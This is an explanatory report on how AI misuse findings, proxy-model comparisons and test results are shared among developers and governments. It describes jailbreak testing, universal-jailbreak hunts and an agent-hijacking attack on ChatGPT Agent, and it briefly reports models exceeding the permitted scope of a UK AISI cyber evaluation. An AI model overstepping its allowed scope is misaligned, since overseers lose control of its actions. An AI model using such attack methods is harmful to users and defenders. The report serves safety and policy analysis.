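# Sharing findings about AI misuse risk among frontier developers, owners of comparison models and governments

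## Misuse findings, proxy models and the parties who need to know

Companies that train large AI models test whether a criminal or hostile state could use them to cause harm, such as by producing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Independent researchers and government institutes run similar tests, and the companies also monitor how customers use released models. A misuse finding is evidence from this work that a model could help someone cause deliberate harm, that it has already done so, or that its protections fail. The person who holds a finding often cannot act on it, because the model may belong to a different company and the likely victim, such as a hospital or a small software project, may not know about the test.

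Most arrangements for sharing these findings date from 2024 or later. The US government has drafted guidelines that base risk estimates on models already in use, the largest developers have signed an agreement to share findings with each other, and several US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring some reports. To understand these arrangements, a reader needs to know what kind of finding is involved, which model it concerns and who could act on it.

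### Capabilities, safeguards and observed misuse

A model has a dangerous capability if it can carry out, or help a person carry out, a step towards serious harm that the person would otherwise have found harder or impossible. The comparison matters, since a model that repeats a library textbook adds little. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, proposed to measure the gain as a ratio:

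$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

HAI is the performance of people working with the model, and H is the performance of people who have only search engines and other ordinary tools. If novices complete 10% of a test task on their own and 30% with a model, then U, the ratio of HAI to H, is 3. If nobody can do any of the task unaided, H is zero and the ratio goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. Someone who receives only the ratio can't distinguish a rise from 1% to 5% from a rise from 15% to 75%, because both give a U of 5. These rises call for rather different responses, so a useful finding also includes HAI and H.

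Even a high ratio is some way from an attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), pointed out that harm to the public often takes a chain of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, along with equipment and materials that no model supplies. (The Institute is the US Commerce Department's AI testing body. Since 2025 its name has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

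A finding about safeguards concerns the measures that limit a user's access to a model's capabilities, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or filtering its answers. A common example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past these measures. The U.S. AI Safety Institute described safeguards as often brittle because a model trained to refuse will often comply once an attacker rewords the request or adds text to it. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the model can do without the safeguard. The same jailbreak may be trivial on a weak model and serious on a strong one, so a tester who reports only the jailbreak leaves the recipient to guess how serious it is.

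Observed misuse is the most direct evidence of misuse risk, but it usually comes last because it requires somebody to have already tried to do harm. The methods for collecting it are immature. In 2025, CAISI held three workshops and conducted a literature review on monitoring released AI systems, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. A lack of observed misuse is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. It is even weaker evidence for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, because people can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it.

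*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, sorts incidents differently, separating attacks on an AI system, such as model theft or hostile inputs, from harm that people cause by using one or that results from its malfunction. Its examples of misuse include help with making a bioweapon and a state running offensive cyber operations through several accounts. Security teams can use existing incident-response guidance for attacks on AI systems, but in May 2026 NIST and CAISI were still only planning recommendations for misuse. Jailbreaks are hard to classify under this scheme because a jailbreak is both an attack on a model and the first step in causing harm with it.

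### Why developers study models that already exist

A developer has to plan its safeguards, security and release before it has a model to test. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), developers can predict a model's overall training loss (roughly, its average error on the training data) before training begins, but individual capabilities can appear too abruptly to be predicted by extrapolation. So developers look at models already in use that may have capabilities similar to those of the planned model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls these proxy models.

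A proxy model stays useful once the new model exists because people have already used it, while the new model has only test scores. If an older model has similar scores on a set of hacking exercises, for example, and its owner knows how often people have misused it and for what, that record is some evidence about how people might misuse the new model.

Proxies tend to be older than the models they stand for, partly because good evidence takes time to gather. Vaccaro and colleagues noted that a large study with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models arrive much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested reusing the studies of older models through a regression:

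$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is the weight given to that score. Researchers would fit the weights on older models, for which they have both human studies and benchmark scores, and then use the new model's scores to estimate U. This takes few resources, but it assumes that the old relationship still holds, which it would not if a capability appeared abruptly. Vaccaro and colleagues would reserve human trials for spot checks and for forecasts that exceed a preset threshold.

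Smaller models are used as proxies because they cost less. To forecast whether a model will memorise a given passage of its training data, researchers have used smaller, fully trained models and early snapshots from the planned model's own training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a miss is much more expensive than a false alarm, because a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run, while a miss means training a full-size model that leaks the passage.

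The best proxy often belongs to another developer. When OpenAI prepared to release the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it knew that it could not recall them, so it wanted to know how much they would add to what people could already download. It could find out only by comparing them with other developers' models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched the larger gpt-oss model on most of its biology tests, and concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

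Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the hostile fine-tuning or the tools that they gave gpt-oss, and so, by their own account, underestimated what those models could do at worst. This made gpt-oss look like a larger step beyond its rivals than it was, which was an error on the side of caution for OpenAI's decision. But if DeepSeek or the developer of Kimi had used the same numbers to measure their own models' risk, they would have underestimated it.

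How much a developer can learn about a model also depends on who owns it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, lets a developer do less work on a new model if it is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". The developer must have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's capabilities, safeguards and relevant design. The chapter assumes a developer has this visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the weights, which few companies will have for a competitor's closed model. A flaw in one company's model can also undo another company's safety argument, because a developer whose reference model loses its safe status has six months to find a replacement or do the work it skipped.

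The proxy model's owner, meaning the company or group that developed it, both has findings to share and needs findings from others. It holds usage records that others would like to see, but it may be the last to hear that an outsider testing its model for comparison has found something dangerous in it.

A proxy task, unlike a proxy model, is a safe exercise that stands in for a harmful one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of measuring whether a model can help someone synthesise a harmless biological agent with properties similar to those of a dangerous one. Success on a proxy task does not always predict success on the real task, and Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check the link first on similar tasks. They suggest as a possible standard that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in new results (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25), which is a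 modest bar. A developer that tests an older model on a harmless task to judge a newer model's danger is inferring from the harmless task to the harmful one, and from the older model to the newer one. Whoever receives the result should know about both inferences.

### Who can act on a finding

The developer of the affected model has the most options, especially before release. It can retrain the model, strengthen its filters, limit access to vetted customers, or hold the model back. It can also use findings about other companies' models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a developer that revises its own safety thresholds after learning of a new capability elsewhere. The owner of a proxy model can take the same steps as long as it controls access to the model. Once it has published the weights, it can still improve the next version and work with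 hosting platforms against copies altered for misuse, but the original stays in circulation.

Cloud companies and model-hosting platforms can secure the weights they store, forbid misuse in their terms of service, and monitor for it. Businesses that build products on a model inherit its flaws and may add others when they set up their own safeguards. They depend on the developer to share what it knows, since they rarely have the staff to test for weapons knowledge themselves.

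Government testers such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can examine models with information that companies lack. On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that, according to Digital Policy Alert, support testing in classified settings and information sharing for voluntary product improvements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Because the improvements are voluntary, CAISI can tell a company what it found, but the company decides what to do. Security agencies know more about who is trying to do harm and how. CDO Magazine reported that the agreements also support work between agencies through TRAINS, a government taskforce on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Police and prosecutors can also go after the people responsible, which developers cannot do.

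Defenders of likely targets can reduce the harm even if nobody can fix the model. These defenders include maintainers of widely used software, operators of hospitals and power grids, and companies that make DNA to order. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's list of ways to lower misuse risk includes working with security professionals to repair vulnerable infrastructure and improving the screening of DNA orders. For an open-weight model, such measures may be most of what can still be done. Defenders need to know what kind of attack has become easier, which systems it threatens, and how soon to expect it, but they seldom need the jailbreak itself.

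Members of the public can report misuse to the police, incident databases or the companies involved, and published findings let them judge whether a developer keeps its promises. But the public can fix very little itself, and public notices also reach attackers.

### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people in the field often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

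| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Several directions | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

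If a developer's own testers discover a new jailbreak that no attacker has used, telling other developers about it is information sharing. If someone then uses the jailbreak in an attack that meets a legal definition of an incident, the developer must report it to the authority named in the law. Blocking the attacker's accounts and fixing the weakness is response, which cannot wait for the report. The Forum warned against assuming that a duty to report creates any capacity to respond.

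The more contentious part of the brief concerns near misses and early warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum argued that these mostly belong in voluntary channels, because broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones and make companies wary of sharing at all. The argument has some force, but it comes from companies of the kind that reporting laws are meant to bind, and members of a voluntary channel choose what to share. This matters for misuse findings because a dangerous capability found in a test has harmed nobody, so a law triggered only by harm would not cover it. Unless the law also covers test results or near misses, others will learn of the finding only if its holder decides to share it.

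### The trouble with details

An engineer usually has to reproduce a weakness to fix it, and so wants the exact prompts, the filter that failed and the model's answers. An attacker would want the same details. A vague warning is safer to send, but the recipient may be unable to find the fault or unsure whether it exists.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, asked whether a developer that discovered a hazard in its own model would warn the public, notify the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. A public warning reaches attackers at the same time as defenders. If the developer tells only the government, other developers whose models have the same weakness won't learn of it unless officials pass it on. A quiet patch protects one model but leaves the owners of similar models unaware of the hazard.

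Under official guidance, deciding what to share is mostly a matter of judgement. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to publish as much as they can about their tests without endangering public safety, and about their safeguards without making them ineffective. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some work on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but adds that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes plans to circulate safety tools that are too hazardous to release publicly.

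How long to keep details private depends on whether anyone can use the time. If a model's owner can close a gap within days, a short delay protects users and does little harm. The European Commission's Code similarly bars a developer from delaying publication of independent evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk. With a dangerous capability in an open-weight model, there is no patch to wait for, so the case for secrecy depends on whether defenders are using the time to prepare.

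Sharing findings also carries risks for the sender. The Frontier Model Forum observed that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that unclear law on what they may share makes this worse. A company that describes a flaw in its own model gives regulators or claimants evidence against itself and may show competitors what the model can do. These fears are strongest for the serious, detailed findings that could most help other developers and defenders.

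## The US draft guidelines that build risk estimates on proxy models

The term "proxy model" comes from *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), a set of voluntary guidelines. The U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. A dual-use foundation model here is a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The guidelines contain seven objectives, each with numbered practices, advice on carrying them out, and a list of records that a developer could keep as evidence.

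Together, the practices form a loop. A developer uses evidence about existing models to forecast its next model's capabilities, tests that forecast, chooses safeguards, releases the model and watches for misuse. The released model can then serve as a proxy for a later model, which may be a rival's. In that case, the rival's forecast depends on evidence that only the first developer holds.

### From an existing model to a release decision

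Under Practice 1.1, a developer starts before the new model exists by choosing proxy models, preferably ones that many people have used and studied. It then collects information on how often they are misused, how useful they are for harmful or dual-use tasks in the real world, and how well their safeguards work. From this it forecasts the new model's capabilities and estimates how uncertain the forecast is. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests looking at models that are much weaker or stronger than the planned one. If a weaker model already presents a misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new model. (Comparison with weaker models also came up in the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5.) If the forecast is uncertain and might include dangerous capabilities, the developer should consider testing more often during development and planning for more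 safeguards.

The developer next describes who might misuse the model, through what chain of tasks, and with what result. Practice 1.3 is to estimate how likely each of these scenarios is and how much harm it would do, compared with what attackers can already do with other tools. The developer bases this estimate partly on evidence of how people have used the proxies, and revises it as more evidence arrives. One of the suggested records is a comparison between past predictions and the actual impact of proxy models, "when and if relevant and accessible". That qualification matters because a developer can usually check its predictions about its own older models, but the impact of a rival's model may be visible only to the rival.

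Once there is a model to test, Practice 4.1 is to interpret its test scores by comparing them with real-world observations of how the proxies have been misused. If suitable proxies are in wide use but information about their real-world performance is unavailable, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that the developer consider making further measurements itself, on harmful or dual-use tasks in a realistic setting, but does not suggest asking the proxies' owners for the information.

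Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, gives an example of such a comparison. In laboratory studies, researchers have found that model A gives people enough help to matter in synthesising a virus. The developer of model B finds that B does significantly worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and concludes that B's risk is manageable. This reasoning has a gap, because a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. The conclusion would follow more easily if the studies had found that A gave too little help to matter. It could also follow if A were already freely available, so that B added nothing to what an attacker could get. But then B's developer would need to know whether A's owner had since restricted access or strengthened its safeguards.

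Proxies also provide evidence about safeguards. Under Practice 5.1, a developer should establish that its safeguards work before relying on them, both by attacking them itself and by monitoring how well the proxies' safeguards resist attack. If attackers regularly get past a rival's filter, a developer planning a similar filter has reason to doubt that it will work. Practice 5.2 is to estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, using the test results, the comparison with proxies and the kind of access users will have. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also recommends considering a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after release, with a larger margin where the risk is more severe or less certain.

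### A forecast with invented numbers

The following example shows how much one missing figure can matter. Its numbers are invented, and because the guidelines do not prescribe a formula, it uses one simple option.

A developer is planning a new model and uses a rival's weaker model as a proxy. The proxy solves 20 out of 100 hacking exercises, and the developer expects its own model to solve 40. The rival's records show 12 successful attacks in a year that would have failed without the proxy. Assume that the two models will have the same number of users and attract the same attackers. The developer could then forecast the yearly number of attacks as

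$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{proxy}} \times \left(\frac{S_{\text{new}}}{S_{\text{proxy}}}\right)^{k} \times g$$

Here A is the number of attacks in a year and S is the test score. The exponent k is how steeply attacks rise with the score. If k is 0, a better score doesn't change the number of attacks, perhaps because attackers lack something the model can't supply. If the score doubles, the number of attacks doubles when k is 1 and quadruples when k is 2. The last term, g, is the share of attacks that would still succeed if the new model had its own safeguards instead of the proxy's.

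The developer doesn't know k, so it tries values from 0 to 2. If the new safeguards are no better than the proxy's, g is 1 and the forecast is 12 to 48 attacks a year. The developer's testers then find that the new safeguards would stop three quarters of these attacks, which reduces g to one quarter and the forecast to between 3 and 12. The developer had decided in advance not to release the model if the forecast could exceed 15, so it releases the model.

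If the rival publishes the test score but withholds the number of attacks, the developer can still search public sources. Appendix E, on cyber misuse, recommends searching forums, news reports and security advisories for misuse of a developer's own models or similar ones. Suppose the developer finds two attacks. If between one in two and one in fifty attacks become public, the true number is between 4 and 100.

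| Attacks per year (invented) | Owner shares its figure | Owner withholds its figure |
|---|---|---|
| With the proxy | 12 | 4 to 100 |
| Forecast for the new model, with safeguards like the proxy's | 12 to 48 | 4 to 400 |
| Forecast for the new model, with its own safeguards | 3 to 12 | 1 to 100 |

The test scores and safeguards are the same in both columns, but the forecast in the second ranges from well below the limit of 15 to far above it. The developer could delay the release, restrict access, or pay for more realistic tests. If it mistook the two public cases for the total, its forecast would be between 0.5 and 2 attacks a year, six times too low, and the release would look safer than it did with the real figure.

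The missing number also makes it harder to learn from what happens after release. Suppose the developer releases the model and there are 12 attacks in the first year. If the developer knows that the proxy also had 12, it can work out that k was 2 and that another doubling of the score might quadruple the number of attacks. Without that number, it can't tell this case from one in which the proxy had 48 attacks and k was 0, in which case another doubling wouldn't change the number of attacks.

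Appendix E also describes a method that requires no figures from a rival. A developer starts with the current yearly cost of a type of attack, for which published data often exist, and estimates how much a model would increase it. In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can carry out 25% more of them (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), and the added risk is a quarter of the baseline. The real effect could be smaller, because each additional target may be harder to break into, or larger, because quicker attacks may attract more attackers. The 20% is a guess until somebody observes attackers using a model, and the owner of a widely used proxy is well placed to do that.

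### Where the findings go after release

Practices 6.1 to 6.5 mostly cover how a developer collects information about misuse. The developer monitors its own service for misuse, asks the platforms that distribute the model to do the same and report back, and works with cloud companies, outside researchers and the police to track incidents. It also plans how to respond to misuse and how each case will inform decisions about later models. This planning matters most for open-weight models, because the developer may be unable to reduce access to them.

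The developer also sets up channels for employees and the public to report problems. It publishes a policy on how outsiders should disclose flaws, promises not to sue or ban researchers who follow the policy in good faith, and pays rewards for the flaws they find. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that the developer could give vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

Practices 7.1 to 7.3 cover sharing information outside the company. Besides publishing regular reports, a developer should, where appropriate, share more detailed information about its risk management with other developers and with businesses that build on its model. This includes its descriptions of likely attackers and their methods, so that companies can build "a joint knowledge base and save resources". Practice 7.3 is to share verified reports of misuse, in a standard format, with third parties such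 as incident databases and other model developers. Other developers need this kind of evidence for Practice 1.1.

Reports under Practice 7.3 may not be enough for a forecast like the one above. Each developer defines for itself which events to report, so two companies' lists may not be comparable. The practice also doesn't include the number of users or requests, which a reader needs to turn a list of incidents into a rate. Twelve attacks among a million users is a hundred times the rate of twelve among a hundred million. The practice sets no deadline either, so a report may arrive too late to inform the other developer's decision to release its model, though it can still help with the next one.

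Some information should not go to other companies. When details are sensitive, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to adjust what they share and with whom, which may mean sharing only with national security authorities. Under Appendix D, which covers chemical and biological risks, a developer might publish its general method, its broad categories of attackers and how it chose its experts, but keep detailed attack scenarios, newly discovered routes to harm, information about specific pathogens and risk estimates for particular scenarios within a limited group. Export controls and rules on dangerous biological research may restrict sharing further.

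These precautions are sensible, but another developer making its own forecast would most want risk estimates for particular scenarios. The Institute expects government agencies to help spread information about misuse risk, but it describes no procedure for passing one developer's finding on to the owner of another affected model.

### What the proxy's owner is asked to do, and what it is told

The guidelines are voluntary, and they contain no advice specifically for a company whose model others are using as a proxy. They give that company the same general encouragement to share as every other developer. The reasons they give are that sharing advances the science of AI safety, saves resources and, according to Appendix E, helps other organisations improve how they detect misuse. These benefits are real, but they go mostly to people outside the company that shares.

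The owner bears most of the legal and competitive risks of sharing. In the invented example, the owner lost nothing by keeping the count to itself, while the other developer faced a delay or a riskier release. The U.S. AI Safety Institute does not propose limiting access to misuse figures to companies that supply their own, which would give owners a reason to take part because most of them also need proxies for their next models.

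The owner of an open-weight model may also have no figures to give. The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, pointed out in its comments on the first draft that finding misuse of such models may require searching media reports and social media. So the owner may know little more about misuse than the developer who is asking.

Findings about a proxy model may also fail to reach its owner. Suppose a developer tests a rival's model for comparison and discovers that it can help with a dangerous task, or that its safeguards fail. Practice 7.3 doesn't cover this, because a test result is not an incident of misuse. Practice 7.2 might, since the records a developer could share with others include its test results and the proxies it used. But the proxy's owner would be only one of several possible recipients, and would hear about the finding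 only if the developer thought it appropriate. If the owner has published a disclosure policy under Practice 6.4, the developer knows where to send the finding, but the guidelines contain no instruction to send it.

Neither Appendix D nor Appendix E includes a step in which the developer contacts the proxy's owner, either to ask for evidence or to pass on what it has found. Appendix D recommends proxy comparison especially to organisations with limited resources, because it spares them much of the testing that others have already done. Appendix E recommends following how attackers and researchers use other companies' models. The EU's reference-model rule at least requires a developer to know enough about the other model before relying on it, whereas the US guidelines let a developer rely on a model it knows little about, as long as it takes the uncertainty into account.

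### What commenters asked for and what changed

Proxy models had a smaller part in the first draft, from July 2024. In it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended estimating a planned model's capabilities from similar, already-tested models. It used the term "proxy model" for an older model that performed similarly to a new one across a broad range of tests, in which case the developer might be able to reuse the older model's results on dangerous capabilities. The second draft added the advice to find out how often people misuse the proxy, how well its safeguards work, and how past predictions compare with its actual impact.

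More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented between the first and second drafts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). They included Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. This group wanted developers to check their forecasts against evidence such as monitoring after release, and NIST moved towards this in the second draft.

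They also wanted developers to report some information directly to the government before release, including the estimated misuse risk and what the government could do to reduce it. If a model was about to make criminals much better at hacking, for example, officials could put more resources into cybersecurity beforehand. The second draft is much weaker on this point. It mentions national security authorities as possible recipients of sensitive records, so a developer could limit a record to them, but it doesn't recommend sending them a warning they could act on.

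Schuett and colleagues made two further requests about sharing. They asked for two-way channels between developers and the businesses that build on their models. Under the second draft, developers would give these businesses more information, but there is no specific channel for replies. They also asked for incident reports to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The heading of Practice 7.3, however, narrowed from "incidents and hazards" in the first draft to only misuse incidents in the second. A hazard that someone finds in a test, before anyone has exploited it, fits the old heading better.

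The changes to who should receive reports also involved a trade-off. In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended sharing information about risk management with people who were independent of the developer and able to hold it to account, for instance by publicly disclosing its failings. The second draft drops that recommendation and says the purpose of this sharing is to advance the science of AI safety. It also adds other model developers to the named recipients of misuse reports, which already included incident databases. These changes probably make the guidelines more useful to a company looking for evidence about a proxy, but less useful to anyone checking whether companies are sharing what they should.

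The AI Alliance objected that the first draft placed too much responsibility on the original developer and treated open models unfairly, since their developers can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people run. It asked for guidance covering everyone involved in supplying and using a model, and for a focus on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond that of existing tools. The second draft includes both, and the AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The focus on marginal risk makes proxies more important, because a developer can't tell what its model adds without knowing what existing models can already do.

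Requests for more structure after release had less effect. In its response to the first draft, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended separate objectives for collecting information and for responding to misuse. The second draft keeps both under Objective 6, as different practices. The Center for Data Innovation, in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked for an incident reporting mechanism to track misuse. The second draft still leaves each developer to set up its own process.

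In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned that vague documents often fail their intended readers, and recommended that developers consult those readers when writing them. For misuse records, those readers would include other developers, who could explain that they need the number of users as well as the number of incidents.

CDT also wanted monitoring to protect users' privacy, and pointed to techniques that show a developer only anonymised, aggregated information about what people type. Its concern was the developer's own access to conversations, but the same techniques would help with sharing. The missing figure in the example was a single yearly total, which an owner could supply without handing over anyone's conversations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the broader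 guidance for other companies in the supply chain, and put risk thresholds first among five further changes it wanted.

The comment period closed on 15 March 2025. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's technology policy database, lists the status from that date as "processing consultation". A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guidelines as still an active initiative, but only as of August 2025. Neither source records a final version, so the January 2025 text appears to be the latest, and a developer that follows it in late 2026 is probably still following a draft.

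## Tests of models that belong to someone else

Under the draft US guidelines, a company that tests a rival's model for comparison can decide whether to tell the rival what it found. In practice, what the owner learns has depended on how the tester got access. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to test each other's models, and government institutes test some models before release with the owners' help. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the owner.

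### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore mostly reflect how well each company had trained its models to refuse, and customers using the full product would have had further protections.

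To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI took 60 questions on subjects its policies prohibit and put each in roughly 20 disguised versions, which makes about 1,200 prompts per model. An automatic grader gave each answer a badness score. The main measure covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts:

$$\text{Goodness@0.1} = \text{mean of } (1 - \text{badness}) \text{ over the most harmful 10\% of attempts}$$

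The two Claude models resisted most of the attacks, as did o3 and o4-mini, though each of the four failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason step by step before they answer, failed much more often. Both Claude models were weakest against one simple way of rewording a request, which o3 resisted better.

The Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, mostly because of grading errors. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and found that the grader had often marked a polite redirection as harmful, and had done so more often for Claude than for the other models. Goodness@0.1 is especially sensitive to such mistakes because it selects the answers that the grader rated worst, which include its false alarms. If OpenAI had shared only the scores, another company using Claude as a proxy would have thought Claude's safeguards were weaker than they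 were.

OpenAI's o4-mini did well on OpenAI's own jailbreak questions but less well in Anthropic's simulated scenarios. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o3 behaved most robustly in those scenarios, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more often willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. This difference is a good argument for outside testing, since a developer tends to train and test against the attacks it has already thought of.

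Each company knew about the tests in advance, since each had to relax its safeguards for them. OpenAI also saw at least the outline of Anthropic's findings before publication, because it discussed them in its own post of 27 August. OpenAI wrote that the misuse results broadly matched work it was already doing, and that GPT-5, released earlier that month, was much better in this respect. It credited part of the improvement to its own new training method. It is hard to tell whether the exchange changed anything in GPT-5 or confirmed what OpenAI already knew.

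Each company got an outside test of its own models in return for opening them up, which is an incentive the US guidelines lack. But the exchanged test results did not include the number of actual attacks, which a developer would still need to forecast misuse of a rival's model. OpenAI described its tests as exploring what models might attempt, without estimating how likely this was in the real world. It also thought more standardised testing tools would make future rounds easier, and that bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could help with this.

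### Government testers with the owner's help

Two weeks later, on 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with those two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest example of a quick fix, in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for a user. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, and the team then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. At first the team thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user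 had logged in. CAISI reported the problem to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

That speed was partly due to the type of flaw. The weakness was partly in ordinary software, OpenAI controlled all the affected systems, and CAISI had a working demonstration, so nobody had to argue about whether the problem was real. Other companies also sell agents, but OpenAI's account covers only its own product and does not mention anyone warning them about this combination of attacks.

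Starting in May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by looking for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the safeguards on many requests. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some refusals removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and turned off individual protections so that the testers could examine one layer at a time.

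The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous requests. UK AISI then attacked the new version. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took. Retraining a classifier and checking that it works usually takes longer than patching software, so one business day is a poor guide to how fast developers can repair safeguards in general.

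UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end of rapid testing, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. The testers could continue because the banning system was off. This made their work more efficient, but it also means that some of their findings would have been much harder for an outsider to reach. If UK AISI passed such a finding to another developer, it would need to describe the access it had, or the recipient would overestimate the danger.

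OpenAI concluded that continuing work with testers can go deeper than a single evaluation before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which initial consultations grew into access at various stages of a model's development. (CAISI also checked the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the model in the June 2026 dispute.)

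NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* are short statements that largely leave the description of results to the companies' posts, though UK AISI's adds that its work depended on non-public tools and information about the safeguards. So the public evidence that OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws in a day comes from OpenAI. The institutes endorsed the posts, which makes a serious error unlikely, but a company chooses which episodes to describe and has little reason to include a slow fix.

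Testers can also notify model owners about events in the test itself. According to OpenAI, UK AISI told it on 3 August 2026 that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber evaluation that began nine days earlier, on 25 July. UK AISI had identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. These events were not misuse, since nobody had asked the models to leave the test area, but they show that a government tester may have to notify two competing owners about one evaluation.

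### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI has published much more about what models can do without their safeguards. On 1 December 2026 it reported on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares it with an earlier range, The Last Ones, which simulated a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones.

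The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for an attacker to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to discover a way in that its designers did not intend. UK AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave these results:

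| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
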